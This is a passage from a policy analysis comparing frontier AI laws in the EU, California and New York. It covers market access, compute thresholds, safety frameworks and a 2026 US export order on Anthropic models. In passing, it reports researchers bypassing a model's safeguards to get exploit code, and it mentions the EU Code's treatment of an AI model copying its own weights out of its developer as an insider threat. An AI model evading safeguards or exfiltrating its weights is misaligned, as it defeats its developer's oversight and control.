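GovAI's data end in May 2026, before there was much enforcement behind the AI Act. Since 2 August, The Next Web reported, the Commission has been able to demand access to models for evaluation, restrict their sale in the EU and impose fines. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reported that the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create new barriers. A company that had treated the Act as paperwork might reasonably become more careful once a regulator could take its product off the market.

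Euronews (2026) predicted that some of the most advanced models would reach Europe only a few weeks late while companies checked their compliance. It suggested that the wait might be worth it if Europeans could trust the models they got. Testing that would require comparing the harm the checks prevent with the use people lose while they wait, and nobody has yet measured either for the AI Act.

One prominent late arrival since August is Muse, an AI agent from Meta that can book trips and make purchases for its users. Faisal (2026), in *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU*, reports that Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September, in Britain about two weeks before the EU, and in the EU on 7 December. EU users therefore waited 90 days after the US launch, and British users about 76.

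The AI Act doesn't explain most of the three-month delay, because Britain has no such act and waited for most of that time too. The difference between the two legal systems accounts for at most the last two weeks, and even those may have a commercial explanation. *Meet Muse* (2026) advertises the agent with local examples, such as a ski weekend in the French Alps and gifts from Berlin's Christmas markets, and services of that kind take time to adapt to each country. Muse also handles a great deal of personal information, so data protection is another plausible cause. One product from the company with the worst record of delays isn't enough evidence to establish whether the law delays access. A better test would repeat GovAI's count after a year of enforcement, with Britain again as the comparison.

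### When companies accept a market's rules

The best-known theory of how companies respond to strict rules suggests the opposite of Reynolds's warning. In *The Brussels Effect*, Columbia law professor Anu Bradford (2012) argued that EU rules often become the world's rules without any treaty, because companies that must follow them in Europe find it easier to follow them everywhere. She calls this the de facto Brussels effect. A de jure effect follows when other governments write the same rules into their own law, sometimes because companies that already comply want their domestic competitors to bear the same cost. A similar process occurred within the United States when New York copied California's frontier law.

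In *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) lists five conditions for the de facto effect and says that only the EU meets them all. The table applies these conditions to frontier models.

| Condition | European Union | A middle-sized country such as Britain |
|---|---|---|
| A market too large to abandon | Yes, with about 450 million people | Valuable, but with fewer than 70 million people |
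| A capable regulator | Yes, the AI Office has powers to inspect and fine | Has technical expertise in AISI, but no regulator for frontier models |
| The will to make strict rules | Yes, though it has postponed some | Uncertain |
| A target that cannot move away | Yes, for sales to people in the EU | Yes, for sales to people in the country |
| A product not worth splitting by market | Partly | Partly |

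The fourth condition matters for drafting because consumers rarely emigrate to use a chatbot, but a company can move a training run or a research team. A British law that applied only to models trained in Britain would give Google DeepMind a reason to train elsewhere, and would not cover models that OpenAI and Anthropic trained abroad. Tying the duties to where a model is available, as existing laws do, avoids both problems.

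The fifth condition is the hardest to apply to AI. Bradford gives several reasons a company might keep to one standard. It may have no legal choice, as with a global merger, which it can't complete in one country and abandon in another. Making separate versions of the product may be technically difficult, or cost more than it saves. Some companies also want a single worldwide reputation.

Training a frontier model fits this description well, since no developer would spend the money to train a separate one for Britain. If the EU makes a developer improve its tests for biological risks or protect its weights better, users elsewhere should benefit too. They should also benefit from a published safety framework, which anyone can read. Access to the finished model is much easier to divide by country. A developer can switch off a model or a feature for accounts in one country while selling the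 identical model in a neighbouring one.

Bradford uses privacy as an example of a case where splitting a product between markets is technically difficult, because companies design their systems once, to the strictest standard. Yet GovAI found that privacy law is the main regulatory reason companies treat Europe differently. These observations can both be correct, because retraining a model that has already been trained on disputed data is expensive, while a company can easily keep that model out of Europe until its lawyers are satisfied.

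*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides a company's decision into two steps. The company first decides whether the market is still worth serving under the new rules, and then whether to sell the compliant version everywhere or make a separate one for that market. A company can also delay release, which costs it some sales but doesn't commit it to leaving or staying. The release data suggest that delay deserves more attention than permanent withdrawal.

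### What a middle-sized country can ask for

A country that fails Bradford's first condition can't expect to set rules for the world. To keep its access to models, it only needs developers to decide that its market is worth the cost of complying with its law, which is a much easier test.

The cost of complying depends heavily on whether the law requires something that other jurisdictions don't. A safety framework written for California and the EU will also work for Britain, but a test that only Britain requires costs the same however small the British market is. If the test cost $20 million a year, that would be 1% of a developer's revenue from a country where it earns $2 billion, and 10% where it earns $200 million. A smaller country should therefore limit its unique requirements to the protections it values most.

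Penalties need similar care. Suppose a developer earns 20% of its revenue in the EU and 4% in Britain. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would equal 15% of the developer's annual EU revenue, but the same maximum in a British law would equal 75% of its annual British revenue. The developer might then leave Britain to avoid even a small chance of that fine. Britain could base the fine on British turnover or set a fixed cap, but either would deter a very large company less.

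These calculations concern commercial sales, not AISI's voluntary access to unreleased models. They also assume that the developer can choose where to sell. Bradford considered resistance from foreign governments but concluded in *Exporting Standards* (2014) that they could do little to counter the EU's rules. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could at least interrupt the supply of a product used worldwide.

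### The June 2026 export directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cyber security. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either one. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

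Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would disable both models for everyone. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could obey the order to cut off foreigners only by cutting off Americans too.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the failure was minor because less capable models on the market could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also reported that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

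The legal basis was new. The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export, although advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. When the department sent the letter, Congress was considering a bill to give the department power to control remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

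The US government let certain trusted partners use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. It also promised the US government earlier access to future models.

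Access to Mythos recovered more slowly. When Fable came back, Anthropic had restored Mythos only to some US organisations and was still negotiating with Washington over access for its other partners, including those abroad. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported. The request was informal, and OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step towards wider release.

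Britain had no frontier law, and AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet British users lost access to the model along with everyone else. When Fable returned, the EU's legislation did not make it the last to regain access. GovAI concludes that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

The June directive showed that Washington can act within hours. Someone who shares Reynolds's caution could argue that this makes good relations with Washington more important, and that a law which annoyed the US government might provoke another order. But the directive's stated concern was a security flaw, and nothing in the episode suggests retaliation for another country's law. The fear of American retaliation also calls for a different response from the fear that companies will leave. Cheaper compliance might keep a company in the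 market, but it would not restore a model that Washington had ordered the company to withdraw. To prepare for such an order, a government would need an agreement with Washington on notice and continued access for allies, and a tested alternative for any public service that depends on a single American model.

The next interruption could last longer than the one in June. American customers also lost access to Fable then, which gave Washington a reason to settle the matter quickly. If developers learn to verify nationality, a future order could cut off only foreign users, and few American voters or businesses would notice.

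## Choosing which developers, models and harms are covered

A law gives only the companies it covers a reason to withhold their models, so its definitions affect access to those models as much as its duties do. California, New York and Illinois have almost identical definitions. The EU's definitions cover more models and more kinds of harm.

### The thresholds in the four laws

In the three states, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These duties apply as soon as a company starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Counting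 affiliates stops a rich parent company from escaping these heavier duties by putting its models in a small subsidiary.

SB 53's basic duties apply to every frontier developer, according to the statute's text as AGORA reproduces it, although CSIS describes the law as covering only developers above the revenue threshold. But the civil penalties in California and New York apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine under it. A drafter who wants smaller developers to comply should make them subject to penalties too.

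The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models by their training compute and what they can generate, with no revenue test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The company that puts the model on the market, called its provider, has basic documentation and copyright duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and poses systemic risk, so its provider must also assess risks, report incidents and secure the model.

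The Act allows for that presumption to be wrong in either direction. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. California has no such power, though SB 53's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and leave the problem to future legislation.

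### Calculating training compute

Developers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows which laws apply to each model if its developer offers it in all four places and has no other frontier model.

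| Model | Developer earns $300 million | Developer earns $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP | EU top tier; no state law | EU top tier; no state law |
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | EU top tier; basic duties in the three states | EU top tier; basic and heavier duties in the three states |

The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only some of them for each token. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report in which a developer applies the EU's method to its own models, counts only the active parameters for these models. If the trillion-parameter model above used 100 billion parameters per token, its total would fall to 1.2 × 10^25. It would still be just inside the EU's top tier, but no state law would apply to it.

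A second method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they actually achieve. That share is often uncertain. *Thomson* gives a total for its largest model that is about 2.2 times what a standard assumption of 30% would have produced. The Commission's guidelines set out both methods, while the state definitions give none. A new law should name a method, or a developer near the threshold could choose whichever one puts it below.

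### Fine-tuning and other later training

The three states add the computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes to the total from the original training run. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP on the original run and 2.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would reach 1.05 × 10^26, crossing the threshold without starting a new model. This rule matters more as developers use a larger share of their computation in the later stages of training.

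Companies that adapt someone else's model may not count as frontier developers. California's definition depends on the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use. New York's excludes companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

The EU treats a company that modifies a model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 4.5 × 10^25 model, the cutoff would be 1.5 × 10^25. If the company can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Anyone who exceeds the cutoff when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties,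 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The one-third rule protects thousands of ordinary businesses that fine-tune models for their own purposes. But it is a poor measure of danger, because removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to reach the threshold. A ban on knowingly distributing a model with its safeguards removed would address that problem more directly than a lower threshold.

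### Which models are above each line

Outsiders can only estimate how many models each threshold covers, because many developers don't publish their training compute.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 in May 2025. Epoch AI separately lists 33 models above 10^25, in a list that stops around the middle of 2025, and names another 22 that it couldn't rule out. In May 2026, CSIS used Epoch's data and found three models above 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Neither Epoch's list nor the CSIS count includes later models such as Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

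The compute estimates for individual models are uncertain. Epoch lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26, above it. Where a developer has disclosed too little, Epoch infers the compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 in its tests. In one test, Epoch estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for a Chinese model, Qwen-2.5 72B, which would put it above the EU's threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it.

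*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing compute rules rely on figures that companies report themselves. A frontier law should at least let the regulator demand the records used to calculate them.

The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 also affects which countries' developers a law covers. Every model that these estimates put above 10^26 is American. Epoch's 10^25 list has twelve developers, including France's Mistral, Saudi Aramco, and China's ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu. A government that copies the American threshold of 10^26 may therefore regulate only American companies, which would be awkward if it fears US retaliation.

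Both thresholds will cover more models over time. Epoch forecast about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from about 10 to about 80. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens more models would soon pass the EU's 10^25 threshold, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it.

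### Efficient models below the line

A compute threshold works only as long as the most dangerous models are the ones trained with the most compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, as a counterexample. Its training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold and about 3% of the American one.

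The largest companies have also stopped scaling up predictably. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models took roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for its initial training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5 used less than that, after the very large GPT-4.5 had disappointed. CSIS's list of models above 10^26 FLOP includes GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

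*Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a frontier model while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge a model it already has, or let a model do more computation each time it answers. The state laws' counting rule covers some of this by requiring a developer to add its own later training to the total. Neither the American nor the European threshold counts the computation a model uses after training, so they don't cover the last method.

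Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. An early version of New York's bill covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million, probably in response to DeepSeek-R1. Legislators later removed the clause, aligning the bill with California's. CSIS thinks that a law naming one technique would not have covered the next one, which is a reason to include a power to designate models by what they can do, however they were made.

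### Compute, spending, revenue and capability

SB 53 lists three useful criteria for choosing a threshold. When California's technology department recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The table applies these criteria to the four main candidate thresholds and adds another, whether the test reflects actual danger.

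| Test | Known before training | Simple | Outsiders can verify | Tracks danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Mostly | Poorly | Roughly |
| Spending on compute | Roughly | Less so | Poorly | Roughly, but less as prices fall |
| Revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes, for listed companies | No |
| Capability | No | No | Only with access to the model | Best |

Several bills included spending tests. SB 1047, for example, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. As computing gets cheaper, a model trained with the same amount of it can fall below the spending threshold. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of capacity. That would cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour but only $69 million at $1, so the same model would no longer be covered.

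Developers can also define the cost of a model narrowly. DeepSeek-R1 reportedly cost only $6 million, but CSIS says the total computing costs behind it seem to have been much higher. A Michigan bill is meant to address this by covering only developers that have spent at least $5 million on the model and at least $100 million on all their models in the past 12 months. That is a better measure of a serious developer than the cost of one training run, though it depends on accounts that a foreign company may not share.

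Revenue is a fair measure of how much compliance work a company can afford, so it is suitable for deciding who has the heavier duties, but it would be a bad test of who should be covered at all. A well-funded laboratory can train a frontier model before it has any customers, and in the three states it would have no duty to write a safety framework until its revenue reached the threshold.

A legislature's main concern is what a model can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. But a law that relied only on capability would leave a developer unsure of its legal position until it had trained and tested the model. It would also reward poor testing, because a developer could avoid being covered by not looking for dangerous capabilities.

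The EU's combination of a compute threshold and evidence about capability is therefore the best available. A company can tell early from the threshold that the law probably applies, and officials can use the evidence to correct the result. But this gives officials discretion, and they could designate a model for political reasons or be too cautious to designate any. A smaller country could limit these risks by publishing its criteria, requiring advice from technical experts and giving the developer a right to reply.

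### Regulating the company instead of the model

A law could instead cover any company whose AI work is large enough, such as one that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing AI. It would then apply to everything dangerous the company builds.

Much of what a frontier law tries to improve depends on the company as a whole. The same security team guards the weights of all its models, and the same managers decide whether a test result is bad enough to delay a launch. A company-based law would also cover a small, efficient model from a leading laboratory, and the company wouldn't have to reassess its legal position with each release.

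SB 53's safety frameworks apply only to frontier models, but its whistleblower section protects certain employees of a frontier developer who report catastrophic risks from any of its foundation models, whatever their size. The statute applies from the start of training, before the company has released anything. Under the EU AI Act, duties generally begin when a company places a model on the market, but the Commission counts some internal uses as market placement, such as using the model to run a process that is essential to a service for customers. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope.

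The main weakness of a company-based law is that it can miss newcomers. A small team that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model would be outside the law until it grew. A spending test would also need a way to separate spending on AI development from spending on the data centres that cloud companies build for their customers.

A combined test would fix most of these problems. The law would apply to a company once it had trained any model above the compute threshold, and the company's safety framework would have to cover every model it builds that could plausibly cause catastrophic harm, including those below the threshold. This should add little cost, because the leading companies already sort models by capability in their own frameworks. A narrow power to designate companies could bring newcomers under the law.

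### Open-weight and foreign models

Writing a law that covers foreign developers is not hard, since the existing laws already do so. SB 53's text contains no territorial limit, as Gluck observes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The state laws also treat publishing weights for download as deployment, so an open-weight release carries the same duties as a commercial one.

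Enforcement is much harder. If a Chinese laboratory with no American office publishes the weights of a model that meets the threshold for coverage and ignores New York's law, the state can't easily hold anyone responsible, because the local companies that host the model have no duties under it.

The EU partly solves this by requiring foreign providers to appoint an EU representative before they put a model on the market there. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from that requirement, and from most of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The provider of a model like DeepSeek-V3, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, could therefore be exempt and have no representative unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk.

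Such gaps matter because an open model can come close to the frontier, as DeepSeek-V3 did. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can download the model and use abilities that a regulated company might restrict, so a country can't rely on a frontier law alone.

A drafter could borrow from product-safety law, which often makes the importer responsible when the manufacturer is abroad. The law could require a large cloud company that offers a foreign frontier model commercially to register it, pass on safety information and report incidents, unless the developer has a local representative. The company couldn't write a safety framework for a model it didn't build, and the rule wouldn't cover people who download the weights for themselves. The rule should exempt small hosts, or it would burden many businesses that have little to do with the risk.

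### Which harms count

The state laws use the figures of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage to define the risks that a developer must look for, and they apply even if no such disaster has happened. The exact numbers matter less for this purpose than they seem to, because a model that could help someone kill 50 people with a pathogen could probably also help them kill 100, the number of deaths used in earlier bills.

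The surrounding wording affects the scope more. The harm must come from a single incident, so a model that ran 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each might fall outside the definition despite causing $2 billion in losses. A fall in a company's share price also doesn't count as damage.

A law's coverage also depends on the link it requires between the model and the harm. The state laws cover any "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a catastrophe. An earlier version of New York's bill required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. That test would have excluded most of the risks that motivate these laws, such as a biological attack, which can be worth guarding against even if it is unlikely.

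All three states exclude risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same information, but not a rival's chatbot. If other models counted, the least careful company's release would lower the standard for everyone else.

The EU's list also includes large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, and providers must report an even broader range of events. CSIS lists these events as the death of or serious harm to a single person, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, rights violations, and serious harm to property or the environment. A model that spread false stories to millions of voters could therefore be a matter for the EU's regulator but not for California's.

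These wider harms are real, but developers agree much less on how to test for them. They can measure whether a model helps a novice through the steps of making a toxin, but it is harder to say how much persuasion counts as manipulation. A regulator that decides this will face accusations of policing political speech. The narrower American list is the better starting point for a frontier statute in a country that already has equality, privacy and election laws. Companies also assess the risks on it already, for California.

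A small country can adopt the American thresholds for deaths and damage without scaling them down to its population. None of the three state definitions requires the harm to happen in the state, and a national law could likewise count harm anywhere in the world.

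## Requiring safety frameworks, risk assessments and published reports

The European and American laws all rely on safety frameworks and on reports about each new model. California and New York let the developer decide how demanding its framework should be, while the EU expects the developer to justify its choices to a regulator.

### The duties step by step

The table compares the two state laws with the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Meta declined to sign the Code, as ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) notes. A company that doesn't sign must still meet its duties under the AI Act and find another way to show the Commission that it complies.

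| Step | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Write a framework | Cover ten listed topics | Cover listed topics to a "state-of-the-art" standard |
| Assess the model | Describe the thresholds and how the company tests for them | Test for four named risks and any others it identifies |
| Decide what risk is acceptable | Describe how results feed into the decision to release | Go ahead only if the company finds the risk acceptable |
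| Apply safeguards | Describe them | Use safeguards that can withstand attack |
| Secure the model | Describe how it protects unreleased weights | Meet a security goal based on likely attackers |
| Publish | Framework and transparency report, with redactions | Full documents to the AI Office, summaries to the public where necessary |
| Update | Review yearly; publish major changes within 30 days | Review at least yearly; log every change |

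New York copied California's ten topics but changed the wording slightly. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate text requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's wording gives its attorney general a slightly better argument against a vague framework, although Morrison Foerster treats the two duties as identical.

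The Code also requires a developer to estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk, which neither state requires. These estimates could give a government early warning of a capability that no model yet has.

A developer might start assessing a model by asking it multiple-choice questions about biology, then have experts try to extract dangerous instructions from it. A more expensive test is an uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. The state laws don't specify any method. The Code requires state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended testing for unexpected abilities. It also requires an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

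A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, so large developers in California and New York must send the government summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, but in New York the regulator has to agree.

SB 53 and the Code differ most on the decision to release a model. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but doesn't specify where to set them or what must happen when a model crosses one. Under the Code, the thresholds for the four named risks must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the current model can do, so that the developer has a plan for the next one. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail.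 If it finds the risk unacceptable, it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

The Code lets developers choose their safeguards, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, blocking harmful answers or giving vetted users access first. The safeguards must suit how they release the model, since a filter on answers is little use once the weights are public.

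The Code requires developers to plan, at a minimum, for an attack by the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They must also plan for insiders, which the Code defines to include an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company. These security duties don't apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

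In the two states, developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries covering the results of their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model, can serve as the report.

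The equivalent European document, the Model Report, goes to the AI Office and is much more detailed. In it, the developer explains why it considers the risk acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. The report also includes at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's responses from each relevant test, which help officials judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or a poor test. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. European officials therefore receive much more information than Californian officials, but the Californian public has a firmer right to information. A new law could require developers to give the regulator the full report and publish a summary in every case.

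The state laws give a developer 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons. This appears to let the developer weaken a safeguard, release a model under the weaker rule and tell the public weeks later. Researchers are already studying undisclosed changes to frameworks (e.g. *Silent Revision*, 2026). Under the Code, developers must give the AI Office the new version, with a log explaining the changes, within five business days of its approval. A simpler rule would be that no change takes effect until the developer has published it.

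In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's drafters say they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties. A country that copies the Code should keep its scope similarly narrow.

### Redactions and false statements

A developer in California or New York may redact information where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. Neither state's statute expressly gives officials a right to see that version, although an attorney general could seek it in an investigation. In the EU, the AI Office receives unredacted frameworks, and also unredacted Model Reports unless national security law prevents this. A government that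 shares Byrne's concern about redacted evidence should copy the European rule.

The two states prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A large developer must also not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. The laws excuse a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

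Suppose a developer announces that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. If the developer hid a test showing the opposite, it has broken the law. If it ran competent tests and later research proved the claim wrong, it has a defence. If its managers sincerely believed the claim but never tested it, they acted in good faith but probably not reasonably. The rule should deter bold claims without evidence. It also gives companies a reason to say less, because vague statements are harder to prove false.

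### How disclosure won in California

California's legislature first tried a stricter bill, SB 1047. Before training a model, a developer would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. A developer can shut down a model on its own servers, but not the copies that others have downloaded.

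The bill also required yearly outside audits and set fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for later violations. For a training run that cost $100 million, the maximum fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. He called for rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, which led to the creation of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of experts. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only the largest models. He therefore probably signed it more because its duties were lighter than because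 of any change in scope.

The working group's report, published in June 2025, argued that governments and the public knew too little about frontier models, and that transparency would provide evidence for better policy. It recommended published safety information, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and outside evaluation. SB 53 adopted key elements of the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It did less on outside evaluation, since it only requires a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators.

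New York moved in the same direction. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The 2026 amendments dropped that ban, replaced most of the text with language from California's law, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Disclosure had two political advantages. Legislators could act without deciding how safe a model has to be, and the companies were already producing most of the documents. The research organisation METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), dates the first voluntary frameworks to September 2023 and counts twelve companies with one by December 2025. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all issued or revised theirs between April and September 2025,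 before Newsom signed SB 53. The law's main contribution was therefore to make existing frameworks binding.

### Publishing a plan, following it and being safe

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the developer doesn't comply with its own framework. This duty to comply is the law's strongest provision, and the common description of SB 53 as a transparency law leaves it out. The law doesn't impose a duty to be safe, which would make the developer answerable for the danger its model poses, whatever its framework says. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but they didn't make that a requirement.

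Suppose a developer has a weak safety framework, which says it will test for biological risk with a multiple-choice exam and add safeguards only if a model could design and produce a new pathogen without human help. Its latest model can't do that, but it can coach a novice through making a known pathogen. The developer runs the exam, reports the score accurately and releases the model with no extra safeguards.

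This developer has probably complied with California's law. Its framework covers the required topics, it followed the framework, and its report was true. The attorney general's best option would be to find a misleading claim, such as a statement that the model posed no serious biological risk. The result would be similar in New York, where the regulator can add publication requirements but the act gives it no clear power to demand a better threshold.

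The plan would fail under the Code. Signatories must consider whether a model makes it significantly easier for people to build biological weapons, and a multiple-choice exam alone is not a state-of-the-art way to test this. The developer would also have to explain why its threshold kept the risk acceptable, and the AI Office could reject the explanation. These requirements come close to a duty to be safe, although the developer still proposes the standard.

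Under a law like SB 1047, the state could sue over the release of a model itself. A court would have to decide how much risk was reasonable and what tests a careful developer would have run, with few settled standards to guide it. The threat of a lawsuit might make companies more careful than any list of topics could, but it might also lead them to hold back useful models, particularly from a small market.

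Suppose a second developer promises three rounds of expert testing for every model. Under pressure to meet a deadline, it runs only two, but its model has strong safeguards and is much safer than the first developer's.

| Duty | Weak plan, faithfully followed | Strong plan, broken once |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan | Met | Met |
| Follow the plan | Met | Broken |
| Be safe | Probably broken | Probably met |

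California could fine a developer that promises three rounds of testing and runs fewer, but probably not one that promises only to "seek expert input where appropriate". A duty to follow one's own plan therefore gives developers a reason to promise less, and a cautious lawyer will prefer the vaguer wording.

A drafter can reduce this problem without adopting a general duty to be safe. The law could require each developer to explain why its tests and thresholds are adequate, and let the regulator send back a framework if the explanation is unreasonable. Officials would judge a document, which is easier than proving in court that a model is dangerous. Developers that have signed the Code already write a similar explanation for the AI Office, so the requirement should add little work for them.

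### Whether disclosure is enough

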